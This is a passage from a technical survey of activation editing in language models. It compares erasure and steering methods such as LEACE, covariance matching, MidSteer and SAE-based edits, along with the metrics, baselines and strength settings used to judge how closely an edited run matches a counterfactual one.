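Here **m** is the overall mean. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation. P picks out the directions that covary with the label, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. For a feature that is either present or absent, and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula reduces to:

edited activation = **h** − [**d**·Σ⁻¹(**h** − **m**) / (**d**·Σ⁻¹**d**)] **d**

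In LEACE, the fraction in brackets measures how much of the feature the activation contains, using the same kind of weights as a linear probe. LEACE then moves the activation along the difference in means.

In the earlier example with two numbers, cheerfulness raised only the first number, while the topic moved both and gave them a correlation of 0.8. Setting the first number to its overall average would erase both cheerfulness and the topic's contribution to that number. LEACE instead sets it to the average plus 0.8 times the second number's deviation from its own average, which preserves the topic's shared influence. With equal numbers of cheerful and gloomy prompts, the mean squared change is 0.61 with LEACE and 1.25 with the overall average.

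Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that projecting out a feature's direction is equivalent to LEACE if the activations have mean zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlations. Raw activations rarely meet any of these conditions.

The choice of erasure method can change an experiment's conclusion. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B and measured how badly the model then predicted text. The error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older method that neither adjusts for correlations nor restores the mean. Erasing random directions left the error at 0.69. Someone using only the older method would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

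Saying that no linear classifier can recover the feature slightly overstates the guarantee. Suppose every prompt without the feature sits at 0, while 90% of prompts with it sit at −1 and 10% sit at 9. Both groups average 0, so a linear predictor trained with cross-entropy learns nothing. But a cut-off at −0.5 correctly sorts 95% of an even mix. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly points out that, in tests that rank pairs of examples, a linear score can still be informative when the group means are equal.

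A language model's later layers are nonlinear, so they may detect a feature that linear predictors can't. Unchanged behaviour after linear erasure is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature.

### Matching the target group's mean and covariance

Erasure hides whether a prompt is about Mary or Mike, but reproducing the Mike run requires an activation that looks like Mike's. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) looked for the affine map that does this with the least average squared change. They apply the map only to the source group, here the prompts about Mary, and leave the target group unchanged.

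If the edited source group only has to match the target group's mean, the best map is addition of **μ**₁ − **μ**₀, the target mean minus the source mean. This gives the familiar difference in means a theoretical justification, provided that the source group is known. If the covariance has to match too, the best map is:

edited activation = **μ**₁ + A(**h** − **μ**₀)

A = Σ₀^(−1/2) (Σ₀^(1/2) Σ₁ Σ₀^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₀^(−1/2)

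Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the two groups' covariance matrices. In one dimension, A is the ratio of the standard deviations, here 1/0.5 = 2. The activation at 1.5 was one standard deviation above its group's average, and it moves to 5 + 2 × 0.5 = 6, which is one standard deviation above the other group's average.

This result assumes that both covariance matrices have full rank. In GPT-2 small's residual stream, that requires at least 769 prompts for each value of the attribute, far more than Makelov and colleagues had for each name. A wrong guess about the source group also causes a larger error than it does with addition. An activation of 5 mistaken for "absent" becomes 5 + 2 × 4 = 13, compared with 9 under addition.

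When both groups follow a normal distribution, Singh and colleagues' map is also the optimal transport map, which turns one distribution into the other with the least squared movement. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) notes that plain addition is the optimal transport map when the covariances are equal. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes two simpler methods, AcT and LinEAS, that fit a separate one-dimensional map for each number in the activation. They need far less data but can't correct the correlations between the numbers. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) uses a more flexible map for concepts that take several distinct forms. It divides each group into clusters and uses a weighted mixture of the maps between them.

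An edit can give a group of activations the right mean and standard deviation without matching each prompt's counterfactual. The map 5 − 2(x − 1) also gives the edited group a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, but it sends 1.5 to 4 instead of 6. The least-squares rule excludes this map because it moves activations further on average. Real counterfactual prompts may not follow that rule, however, and if the feature adds a fixed vector, the right answer is 5.5. We can only tell which map is right by comparing pairs of original and counterfactual prompts.

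Singh and colleagues tested the maps on group-level outcomes. They edited representations of biographies of men to resemble those of women, then trained a classifier to predict each person's profession. With Llama-2-7B, the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognized their profession was 0.143 without an edit, 0.139 with mean matching and 0.085 when the covariance matched too. In GPT-2 large, mean matching cut the measured probability of toxic text from 25% to 16%, and matching the covariance as well cut it to 9%, with some loss of fluency. Matching the covariance helped in both tests, but neither test compared an edited activation with the one a rewritten text would have produced.

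### One-way swaps between concepts

One way to swap two concepts among many, such as horses and motorcycles, is to reflect the activation. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that the least-squares version, LEACE-Switch, doubles the step that LEACE takes. In the example, it reflects the coordinate around 3, so 1.5 becomes 4.5. An activation slightly above its group's average ends up slightly below the other group's average. The reflection also removes the feature from prompts that already have it. It assumes that every prompt belongs to one of the two groups, which is false for horses and motorcycles.

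MidSteer, the more general method, requires the edited activations to covary with the source label as the original activations covaried with the target label. Call the original covariances **s** for the source and **t** for the target. For one pair of concepts and an invertible Σ, the affine map that satisfies this with the least squared change is:

edited activation = **h** + [**s**·Σ⁻¹(**h** − **m**) / (**s**·Σ⁻¹**s**)] (**t** − **s**)

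The term in brackets is the amount of the source pattern in the activation, and the edit replaces that amount with the target pattern. The theorem requires **s** to be nonzero, so the source concept must be linearly detectable to some degree at the chosen layer. If **t** is zero, the formula becomes LEACE.

The average of the edited horse prompts matches the motorcycle average only if horses and motorcycles are equally common in the data. If motorcycles are half as common, the edited horse average is only half as far from the overall mean as the motorcycle average. The theorem's edit also changes the average of the motorcycle prompts unless **s**·Σ⁻¹**t** is zero, which means that the two patterns are unrelated after whitening.

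In tests on the image generator SDXL, all the methods turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. But on prompts that asked for a motorcycle, both kinds of reflection lowered a score for how well the image fits "motorcycle" from 70.7 to about 53, while MidSteer left it unchanged. On Llama-2-7B-chat, Gaintseva and colleagues tried to change toxicity into helpfulness. At the highest strength, MidSteer lowered a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, compared with 0.346 for LEACE-Switch. The helpfulness score stayed at 0.117, so the experiment shows some removal of toxicity but no sign that helpfulness replaced it.

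### Nonlinear maps and exact counterfactuals

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) derives counterfactuals from erasure. For example, suppose an "absent" activation at 1.5 and a "present" one at 6 are each one standard deviation above their group's average. An eraser that maps both to the same point hides which group they came from but keeps everything else. To produce a "present" counterfactual, the method applies the "absent" group's map to reach that shared point, then reverses the "present" group's map, turning 1.5 into 6.

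Saillenfest shows that if each group's map is invertible and all the groups end up with the same distribution, this procedure turns the source distribution into exactly the target distribution. The proof assumes that a perfect classifier can identify the source group and that each group's activations cover the whole space. It doesn't show that each activation is mapped to its correct counterpart, since infinitely many maps meet the conditions. MUtE uses one that moves activations mostly along the difference in means.

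Saillenfest changed the gender in embeddings of 628 short biographies and used another model to turn the edited embeddings back into text. The table compares the results with embeddings of properly rewritten biographies. BLEU measures how closely the wording matches the rewritten text, and 100 is a perfect match.

| Source of the embedding | Gendered words that match the target | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
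| Rewritten biography | 98% | 79 |
| Difference in means | 46% | 61 |
| Matching mean and covariance | 65% | 60 |
| MUtE | 85% | 33 |

Saillenfest says the simpler maps have high overlap because they change too little. That explains part of the pattern, but the rewritten biographies score well on both measures, so a good gender swap doesn't require a low BLEU. MUtE evidently changes more than gender. In one biography, it moved a college from Pennsylvania to South Carolina.

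Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to compress each activation into a code that is independent of the feature, and a decoder to rebuild the activation from the code plus the feature's value. Changing that value before decoding gives the counterfactual. They prove that the counterfactual is exact if:

- the feature is independent of everything else that determines the activation, and the two together determine it uniquely;
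- the decoder rebuilds every activation perfectly, and the code is fully independent of the feature;
- the distribution of everything else has no symmetry, so that no reshuffling leaves it unchanged.

The last condition rules out the ambiguity between 4 and 6. A normal distribution fails it because it looks the same after reflection, so either answer would meet all the other conditions. Balanced prompts usually fail it too, because they make every combination of the other attributes equally common. With such prompts, a decoder could change John to Peter whenever it changed Mary to Mike and still rebuild every original activation perfectly.

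Simai and colleagues state that training isn't guaranteed to reach the ideal conditions. For steering, they add only the difference between two decoded versions, one for each value of the feature, so that errors common to both cancel. On Qwen2.5-7B, with continuations equally close to the prompt's topic, their nonlinear map cut average toxicity from 0.163 to 0.074, compared with 0.078 for matching mean and covariance. At the highest strength both methods reached 0.018, and theirs produced somewhat more fluent text. The gains over matching mean and covariance are modest, and detoxification results don't test whether the counterfactuals are exact.

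For most edits, the simpler operations are the place to start:

| Goal | Operation | Error to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Give a feature to prompts that lack it | Add the difference in means | Overshoots where the feature is already present |
| Change one labelled value to another | Swap the two values' vectors | Keeps anything else particular to the old value |
| Give every prompt a typical amount, or remove the feature | Set the coordinate to the "present" or "absent" average | Erases individual variation |
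| Hide a feature from linear readouts | LEACE | Nonlinear layers may still read it, and the result may resemble no real prompt |
| Make one group resemble another | Match the mean and covariance | May pair individuals wrongly, and misjudged source prompts land far off |
| Turn one concept into another, in one direction | MidSteer | Moves target prompts too if the concepts' patterns overlap |

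## Measuring how closely an edited run matches a counterfactual run

An edit's score depends as much on the measure as on the reference used for comparison. The same edit can match one reasonable reference almost perfectly and differ greatly from another. An edit can also improve the match on one measure while making it worse on another.

### The full run and the patched run

Someone steering a model usually wants to know whether the edited model behaves as if it had read the other prompt, and comparing the edit with the full counterfactual run tests this. A comparison with the patched run tests only whether the feature directions produce the right activation at the edited site.

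Suppose the logit difference between Mike and Mary is −4 in the original run and +4 in the counterfactual run. Patching one site raises it to +1, and editing the same site raises it to +0.8. The edit then has 96% of the patch's effect, but only 60% of the effect of changing the prompt. Errors in the feature directions account for only 0.2 of the remaining 3.2 gap. The other 3.0 remains because activations elsewhere still encode Mary, so better directions at this site would not recover it. Raising the steering strength could bring the logit difference to +4, but the edited activation would then lie well beyond the one the Mike prompt produces.

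Sometimes the two references imply different answers. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" should end in "Mary", even if the first two names are swapped. In the original sentence, the S-inhibition heads reduce the name mover heads' attention to the second name, while in the swapped sentence they reduce attention to the first. If the S-inhibition heads' outputs are copied from the "John and Mary" prompt into the "Mary and John" prompt, the activations at the two names still reflect the original order. The name mover heads therefore attend less to Mary, and the model becomes more likely to answer "John".

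An accurate edit of the order at this site should do the same, and so make the model worse at the task. If the edit is compared with the full counterfactual run, where the answer is "Mary", it looks like a failure, and leaving the model alone looks close to perfect. Makelov and colleagues use the patched run as their ground truth because it contains the activation that the edit tries to approximate.

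If the patch covers too little of the model, the patched and edited runs can agree simply because neither intervention changes the answer. This is more likely in GPT-2 small, which has backup heads that take over when the main name-mover heads fail, so Makelov and colleagues patch and edit whole groups of heads at once. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares steering with copying a matched prompt's activation into one token after one layer, and also measures the effect of sustained patching. Anyone reporting agreement with a patched run should say which tokens and layers the patch covered.

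### What each measure counts

The simplest measure is the share of prompts on which the edited run and the counterfactual run have the same most probable next token. Makelov and colleagues call this edit accuracy. It is easy to understand, but it does not capture differences in the top token's probability or in the probabilities of the other tokens.

Interchange intervention accuracy also counts matching answers, but it takes the expected answer from a hypothesis about how the model works. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrates this with addition. The hypothesis is that the model stores whether to carry a one. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry and 30 + 47 does not, so if the researcher replaces the features that supposedly hold the carry in the first sum with those from the second, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Because 17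 + 25 always needs a carry, there is no counterfactual run to compare with. A low score could mean that the features are wrong or that the model doesn't carry ones in this way.

The logit difference registers changes too small to alter the top token, which is why Wang and colleagues used it to trace the name circuit. Its weakness is that it covers only two tokens. KL divergence compares the two probability distributions over the whole vocabulary:

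KL(counterfactual ‖ edited) = Σ p(token) × log[p(token) / q(token)]

Here p is the token's probability in the counterfactual run and q is its probability in the edited run. With natural logarithms, the result is in units called nats. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

These measures can rank the same edits very differently. Suppose the counterfactual run gives Mike a probability of 0.55 and Mary 0.45, so that the logit difference is 0.20. Here are three possible edited runs:

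| Edited run | Same top token? | Logit difference, Mike minus Mary | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mike 0.95, Mary 0.05 | Yes | 2.94 | 0.69 nats |
| Mike 0.45, Mary 0.55 | No | −0.20 | 0.02 nats |
| Mike 0.055, Mary 0.045, "the" 0.90 | No | 0.20 | 2.30 nats |

Only the first edit counts as a match under the top-token measure, although the second is much closer to the counterfactual run. The third edit gives exactly the right logit difference, even though the model has mostly stopped predicting names.

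KL divergence is the best single measure of fidelity among these, but it is not symmetric. For the first edit, swapping the two distributions in the formula gives 0.41 nats instead of 0.69, so a report has to state the order. KL divergence also puts little weight on improbable tokens. *FishBack* (2026) gives an approximation for small changes, which in terms of logits is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. Adding 1 to every logit therefore adds nothing to the divergence, and reordering tokens that the model would almost never choose adds almost nothing.

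A low total can also hide where the remaining error lies. *FishBack* removes the tokens that express the target concept, rescales the other probabilities to sum to 1, and measures the KL divergence between the distributions before and after steering. This works when changing the concept shouldn't affect any other predictions. If a real counterfactual prompt would change other words too, the steered distribution over the remaining tokens should be compared with the counterfactual run's distribution over the same tokens.

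*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses a directional version that involves two reference runs. Its reason is that a large KL divergence from one run doesn't show that the model has moved towards the other, since it may have moved away from both. Applied to an edit, the formula would be:

KL(original ‖ edited) − KL(counterfactual ‖ edited)

The paper uses this to check its conclusions from logit differences. It works well for finding the direction of an effect, but it would be a bad measure of fidelity because an edit can score higher by overshooting the counterfactual run than by matching it. If the original run gave Mike 0.10 and Mary 0.90, an edit that matched the counterfactual run exactly would score 0.45, while the edit that gave Mike 0.95 would score 1.69.

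Finally, one can skip the output and measure the distance between activations, usually as a fraction of the distance that the edit had to cover:

relative distance = ‖edited − counterfactual‖ / ‖original − counterfactual‖

A relative distance of 0 means a perfect match, and 1 means the edit is no better than leaving the activation alone. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses a similar relative error to compare steered activations with those from a prompted run. Measuring distance doesn't require deciding which tokens matter, but it counts every direction equally, while later layers respond to some directions far more than others. If an edit has a relative distance of 0.1, all of that error could be in a direction that determines the answer.

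Makelov and colleagues added a check of individual attributes. They trained linear probes to predict the two names and their order from each activation, then applied them to the edited activations. If an edit changes only the name that isn't repeated, the probes should predict the new name while still predicting the original repeated name and order, and they mostly did. This check can catch an edit that disturbs the wrong attribute, but it doesn't show that later layers use the names the probes predict.

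### Floors and ceilings

A raw score means little without a floor, which is the score with no edit, and a ceiling, which is the best score available. The useful number is the share of the gap between them that the edit closes:

share closed = (edited score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the unedited run agrees with the counterfactual run on 60% of prompts and the edited run agrees on 85%, the edit closes (85 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 62.5% of the gap to full agreement. If the unedited run agreed on only 20%, an edit that reached 85% would close about 81% of the gap.

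Makelov and colleagues report a no-edit baseline for a task about years. Given a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1714 to the year 17", the model should continue with two digits that make a later year. They changed the starting year inside GPT-2 small by exchanging as few as two SAE features in the outputs of seven attention heads. The edited run's predictions matched the patched run's 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit, so the edit closed 84% of the gap between the unedited rate and perfect agreement.

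The ceiling is often below 100% when the score is the model's accuracy on the new answer. In the children's stories from the first section, the edit reached 73% accuracy on the new animal, compared with 77.1% for patching. Even the unedited model picks the right animal only 75.9% of the time. If it spreads its mistakes evenly over the five wrong animals, it picks each about 5% of the time, which is the floor. On that assumption, the edit closes about 94% of the gap between no edit and patching.

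The same correction works for logit differences. Mueller and colleagues use it to judge circuits, which are subsets of a model's components that are supposed to perform a task. The floor is the model with every component ablated, and the ceiling is the full model. Because a ratio of logit differences can exceed 1, they report one score that treats higher as better and another that measures the distance from 1 in either direction. Someone who only wants the model to write "Mike" might prefer the first, but showing that an edit reproduces a counterfactual run requires the second.

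Averages can also hide errors on individual prompts. If half the edits have twice the right effect and the other half have none, the average ratio is 1. Reporting the typical error on individual prompts avoids this problem. Makelov and colleagues instead report ratios of average logit differences when they test whether a dictionary can replace the activations. They checked that the values cluster around the average, so a few extreme prompts don't dominate the result.

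With KL divergence, the floor can show when an edit makes the match worse. In the earlier example, the original run gives Mike 0.10 and Mary 0.90, and the counterfactual run gives them 0.55 and 0.45. The divergence between the counterfactual and original runs is 0.63 nats. An edit that gives Mike 0.95 has a divergence of 0.69 nats. It makes Mike the top token, as in the counterfactual run, but leaves the model's output further from that run than the original output was.

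Researchers can also raise the highest achievable score by choosing which prompts to test. In their tests of swapped features, Mueller and colleagues drop every example where the model answers the original or a counterfactual prompt wrongly. This makes sense for studying how the model gets the right answer, but the resulting score doesn't apply to the prompts that were removed. In longer texts, random sampling makes even identical models produce different outputs, unless both runs use the same random draws.

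### The name-swapping experiments

For the name task, Makelov and colleagues edited activations in the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in GPT-2 small. The known circuit predicts a different result in each place:

| Activations edited | Changing the other name (Mary) | Changing the repeated name (John) or the order |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the heads that detect the repetition | No effect | Smaller logit difference |
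| Inputs or outputs of the S-inhibition heads | No effect | Smaller logit difference |
| Queries and keys of the name movers | Unclear | Little effect, if the queries and keys change together |
| Outputs of the name movers | The model predicts the new name | Little effect |

The inputs in the second row are the heads' "values", the vectors that an attention head mixes and passes on. The name mover rows include the backup heads. Another variant changed only the name movers' queries.

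Each edit swapped one vector from the dictionary of averages for another in every head of the chosen group. The score was how often the edited run and the patched run had the same top token.

The 2024 preprint by Makelov and colleagues reported that the edits always agreed with the patched run more than 80% of the time, excluding edits to the repeated name, for which the test could show little. The 2025 published version presents the results in charts and omits this summary. Its main comparison covers edits to the other name and the order, and the repeated name appears only in an appendix. The 80% figure is raw agreement, so the share of the gap closed is lower than the agreement rate wherever the unedited run already agreed some of the time.

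The repeated name is hard to test because replacing it doesn't change the right answer. If John becomes Peter, the sentence should still end in "Mary". The order signal also still steers the name movers away from the repeated name's position, so even a patched run usually gives the same answer as the unedited one. If the two runs agreed on 97% of 250 prompts, an edit could improve agreement by at most three percentage points. The standard error of that 97% score is about one point, so chance alone could move the share of the gap closed by a third or more.

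The model still uses the repeated name. In the queries of one name mover head, removing the information about either name changes the logit difference by about 0.5, while the average logit difference on this task is 3.3. An effect of that size rarely changes the top token, but a comparison of logit differences would detect it. The top-token score is therefore the wrong measure for this attribute, because a high score is almost no evidence that the feature directions are good.

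The other results are good evidence that simple averages can work as feature directions. The edits changed one vector per head and usually had the same effect on the answer as the real activation. The results don't show how closely the probabilities matched, since an edit that produces the right top token can still be 0.69 nats or more from the counterfactual run. They also come from a small model released in 2019 and from sentences built on three templates.

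### Labelled features against sparse autoencoders

Makelov and colleagues built the supervised dictionary mainly as a standard for judging SAEs. An SAE might represent Mary with several features, each active in different contexts, so they let the search described in the previous section choose different features for each prompt. They also limited how many features it could change.

A limit on the number of features doesn't limit the size of the edit, so the study also measures how much of the activation an edit removes. If feature i contributes the vector **c**ᵢ to the SAE's reconstruction, and **r** is the sum of all these contributions, then the feature's weight is:

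weight of feature i = (**c**ᵢ · **r**) / ‖**r**‖²

The weights add up to 1, so an edit that removes features with a total weight near 1 removes nearly everything the SAE found in the activation, including the attributes the edit was supposed to leave alone. The weight removed by the supervised edit is the standard for comparison.

In the preprint, the SAEs did clearly worse. Those trained on name prompts could change the order and, to a small extent, the other name. However, they had to change more features than the supervised dictionary did, and their most successful edits removed more of the activation. SAEs trained on general web text often had to change 32 or more features to have a noticeable effect, and some of their edits removed almost the whole reconstruction. They performed only about as well as SAEs forced to use random directions.

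A follow-up, *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024), changed this conclusion for the SAEs trained on name prompts. It compared ordinary SAEs with gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature is present and how strong it is, and top-K SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. Makelov picked the SAEs best suited to editing with a rule that takes little compute. Gated and top-K SAEs generally did better than ordinary ones. The abstract also says that top-K SAEs "almost match" supervised features in edit quality, a slightly weaker claim than the title's.

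The published version of the original study adopts the newer result. Each SAE edit can now change two features, the same number as a supervised edit, and the top-K SAEs represent each activation with three features, as the supervised dictionary does. With these settings, ordinary SAEs were still much worse than supervised features, but gated and especially top-K SAEs were competitive with them. The preprint's conclusion that SAEs fall short of supervised features therefore no longer holds in general for this task. Much of the original gap came from the type of SAE and how the researchers had selected it.

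The comparison still favours the SAEs in one respect, because their search uses the actual counterfactual activation to pick the best features for each prompt, whereas a supervised edit uses the same two vectors for every change from Mary to Mike. The SAEs were less competitive when the researchers picked features by how reliably they marked the relevant name or order. Even then, the researchers took the added features and their strengths from the counterfactual activation.

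The result is also limited because the SAEs succeeded only when trained on prompts in the same format as the test, which takes nearly as much preparation as labelling the prompts. For an attribute that someone can label, averaging is simpler and, on this evidence, at least as accurate. SAEs are more useful when nobody knows in advance which attributes to label.

### Larger models and other tasks

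Wang and colleagues had to work out the name circuit in detail before Makelov and colleagues knew where to edit. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, automate that step with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate what a patch would do:

estimated effect ≈ (counterfactual activation − original activation) · gradient of the logit difference

The gradient measures how quickly the logit difference changes as each number in the activation changes. One backward pass gives the gradients for the whole model, so estimating effects this way takes much less compute than patching every connection separately. For each of 250 pairs of prompts, Venhoff and colleagues averaged the gradients from the original and counterfactual prompts. They kept the connections between attention heads with the largest estimated effects, then built supervised dictionaries at those sites from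 10,000 prompts.

On the name task in GPT-2 small, the edits succeeded more than 90% of the time in every group of sites. Venhoff and colleagues also tested a task in which the model continues a pattern from earlier in the prompt, and the edits succeeded more than 80% of the time in Pythia 70M, GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. Public SAEs did much worse. For one attribute in Gemma-2-2B, the success rate rose from 0% without an edit to only 40 to 50% when the search could change 16 features. These SAEs were trained on general text, and general-text SAEs also performed poorly in GPT-2 small.

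*SAGE* chooses sites where patching has a large effect, which helps with the floor because the unedited and patched runs differ substantially there. But the success rates therefore describe sites where the attribute matters most, and edits elsewhere may do worse. The gradient estimates used to choose sites can also miss a site if the effect of patching is far from linear.

One result from *SAGE* shows again why the choice of reference run matters. At the sites where patching the repeated name raised the logit difference most, editing that name often made GPT-2 small predict a generic word such as "the". Venhoff and colleagues think the edit weakened the signal against the repeated name instead of replacing it. Since the edits agreed with the patched run more than 90% of the time, the patched run presumably made the same switch. A full counterfactual run, with a different repeated name in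 the prompt, should still answer "Mary". The edit therefore reproduces the real activation's effect at those sites, but it wouldn't make the model behave as if it had read the counterfactual prompt.

*MIB* covers more kinds of attributes and models up to Llama-3.1 8B. It tests whether swapping a set of features has the effect that a simple algorithm predicts. For multiple-choice questions, for example, the algorithm finds the position of the right answer, then looks up its letter. If the position features come from a prompt whose right answer is third, the model should give the letter of the third option in the original question.

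The table gives each method's interchange intervention accuracy (%) at its best layer in Llama-3.1 8B. "Selected neurons" means patching a learned subset of the activation's ordinary coordinates, "Selected SAE features" means patching a learned subset of SAE features, and "Whole vector" means patching the entire activation.

| Attribute swapped | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected SAE features | Whole vector |
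|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, simple questions | 91 | 73 | 65 | 68 |
| Position of the answer, science questions | 84 | 82 | 67 | 72 |
| Carried one in addition | 65 | 58 | 55 | 45 |
| Continent of a city | 83 | 80 | 72 | 62 |
| Country of a city | 64 | 59 | 57 | 53 |

DAS does best in every row, as expected, because it trains its directions to score well on this measure. More surprisingly, SAE features do no better than ordinary coordinates. But *MIB* used public SAEs trained on general text, so its results are weak evidence about SAEs trained for one task, such as the tuned SAEs that succeeded on names.

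The scores for cities also look different when compared with an unedited model's score. An unedited model should be right about half the time, because half of the prompts ask about the attribute that changes and half ask about another one. Starting from 50%, DAS closes 66% of the gap for continents and only 28% for countries. Both figures are somewhat high because they come from the best layer. Averaged over layers, accuracy is 75% for continents and 58% for countries.

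Whole-vector patching scores badly here because the city prompts differ in more than one attribute. Replacing Paris's activation with Tokyo's changes the continent, country and language together. A good edit of the continent should leave the country and language alone, so it should not match the patched run. In the name experiments, the counterfactual prompt differed in a single attribute, so the patched activation was exactly what an edit should produce. The patched run is a suitable reference only if the site encodes no other difference between the two prompts.

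In the name task, *MIB* predicts the logit difference from two signals in the S-inhibition heads, one for the repeated name and one for its position. DAS had a mean squared error of 2.08 for the name and 2.20 for the position, so a typical error was about 1.4 to 1.5 logits. Assigning each signal to whole heads gave typical errors of about 1.6 to 1.7. These errors are large, since the average logit difference in this task is only a little over 3. Part of the error may come from the simple formula that makes the predictions rather than from the features.

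None of the methods in this part of *MIB* is a dictionary of averages. The benchmark provides harder tests for such a dictionary, but the evidence that averages work beyond GPT-2 small comes mainly from *SAGE*, which used short prompts with a fixed form and models of at most 2 billion parameters. The arithmetic results suggest that other attributes could be much harder. No method beat chance at finding the carried 1 in Gemma-2 2B, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not have such a variable.

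Open-ended writing usually has no single correct counterfactual answer, so researchers tend to measure whether the requested feature appears. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tried to make four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama3-8b, mention ten topics such as coffee, chess and yoga. They used 210 prompts that could plausibly lead to any of them, and counted an edit as successful if the topic word appeared in the output. To compare methods fairly, they plotted success against the size of the edit relative to the original activation.

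The logit lens and tuned lens, which connect an activation to the tokens it would predict, were usually the most successful methods. SAEs, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits. The probes had identified the topics of test sentences with 100% accuracy, so accurate detection again did not guarantee an effective edit. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the probes and steering vectors learned accidental features of the training sentences, and that many SAE features had inaccurate labels.

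Success here is a much weaker standard than fidelity. One edited model wrote that the coolest wildlife it had ever spotted was a yoga class in a tree. The edit counted as a success because the word "yoga" appeared, but a model asked to mention yoga would probably have worked it in more sensibly. For the three models that could follow instructions, Bhalla and colleagues made that comparison by asking them to talk about the topic. Prompting gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the edits. A prompted run is only one of many possible counterfactual runs for a topic or a tone, but it shows how well the same model can write with the feature present.

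## Setting the strength, the token positions and the layers

Swapping Mary for Mike involves few choices. The average activations determine how far to move, and the task makes the final "to" and the name mover heads the natural places to edit. Steering a tone of voice requires choosing how far to move the activations, at which of perhaps several hundred tokens, and in which layers. The same feature direction can work well or ruin the text depending on these choices.

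### Sweeping the strength

Most people choose the strength by generating text at a range of strengths, having a judge model score it for the target behaviour and for coherence, and keeping the strength that best balances the two. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which moves text between a calm and a stormy register, reports a sweep over 28 layers and eight strengths. Middle layers at high strength changed the register most, but coherence fell as the strength rose. Moving from calm to stormy was easier than moving back, so a strength tuned in one direction may not suit the other.

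Each strength in the sweep is a fraction, from 0.05 to 0.5, of the residual stream's average length at the steered layer. Raw multipliers are much harder to compare. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work in which scales below 50 changed behaviour and preserved capabilities, but a scale of 50 is hard to interpret without the lengths of the vector and the activation.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AXBENCH*, a benchmark in which a model answers ordinary instructions while an edit pushes it to bring in a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge model gives each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. For each concept, they tried 14 strengths and chose the best on five instructions. They reported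 its score on five others, which keeps lucky results in the selection from inflating the score.

Relevance to the instruction fell steadily as the steering strength rose, for every steering method tested. The concept score mostly kept rising in later layers, but in earlier layers it rose and then fell.

These sweeps are used to find the settings that give the best control. When the goal is to match a counterfactual run, it makes more sense to choose the strength that gives the lowest average KL divergence between the edited and counterfactual output distributions on held-out prompts. If the direction is an unscaled difference in means, a strength of 1 is the natural starting point. If the best strength is far from 1, the estimated direction may be too short, or the edit may be compensating for token positions or layers it leaves unchanged.

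### Why the best strength varies by prompt

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified model in which the edited vector feeds straight into the logits. Each token z has a slope M(z), which is its average log probability after prompts with the concept minus its average after prompts without it. At steering strength α, the new probability is:

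p(z, edited) ∝ p(z, original) × e^(αM(z))

A token's probability rises as long as its slope is above the average slope of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. But raising the strength also raises that average, because tokens with high slopes take a growing share of the probability. Most tokens therefore rise in probability and then fall, and only those with the highest slope keep rising.

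Suppose the candidates are "the", "happy" and "ecstatic", with slopes of 0, 1 and 2. The table compares a neutral prompt with one that is already fairly cheerful.

| | Neutral prompt | Cheerful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities ("the", "happy", "ecstatic") | 90%, 9%, 1% | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| Strength at which "happy" peaks | 2.25 | 0.90 |
| Probabilities at strength 2.25 | 34%, 32%, 34% | 5%, 23%, 72% |

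The strength that works for the neutral prompt pushes the cheerful one well past "happy". Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they tested real language models. The share of generated texts that showed the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, except in some cases where punctuation marks became the most probable tokens.

For a small steering strength α, the increase in cross-entropy on general text can be proved to be about ½α² times the average variance of the slopes, so doubling α roughly quadruples the increase. The proof assumes that the model has already learned its training text perfectly, in which case any change can only make its predictions worse. On a million tokens of web text, the cross-entropy of real models followed the expected U shape around zero strength. But an instruction to be cheerful would also make a model worse at predicting ordinary web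 text, so a faithful edit should produce some increase.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest a two-step sweep of strengths. The first step finds the strength at which the output collapses onto a few tokens or no longer depends on the prompt. The second searches lower strengths for the one at which the concept is most present while the loss in quality stays within a fixed limit.

Another approach is to set the strength separately for each prompt. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) lowers the strength when the activation already agrees with the desired behaviour. It also weakens the edit, or switches it off, when the prompt is unlike the labelled examples. Without this second adjustment, the method could strongly edit an activation that points away from the desired behaviour even when the examples provide little information about that kind of prompt.

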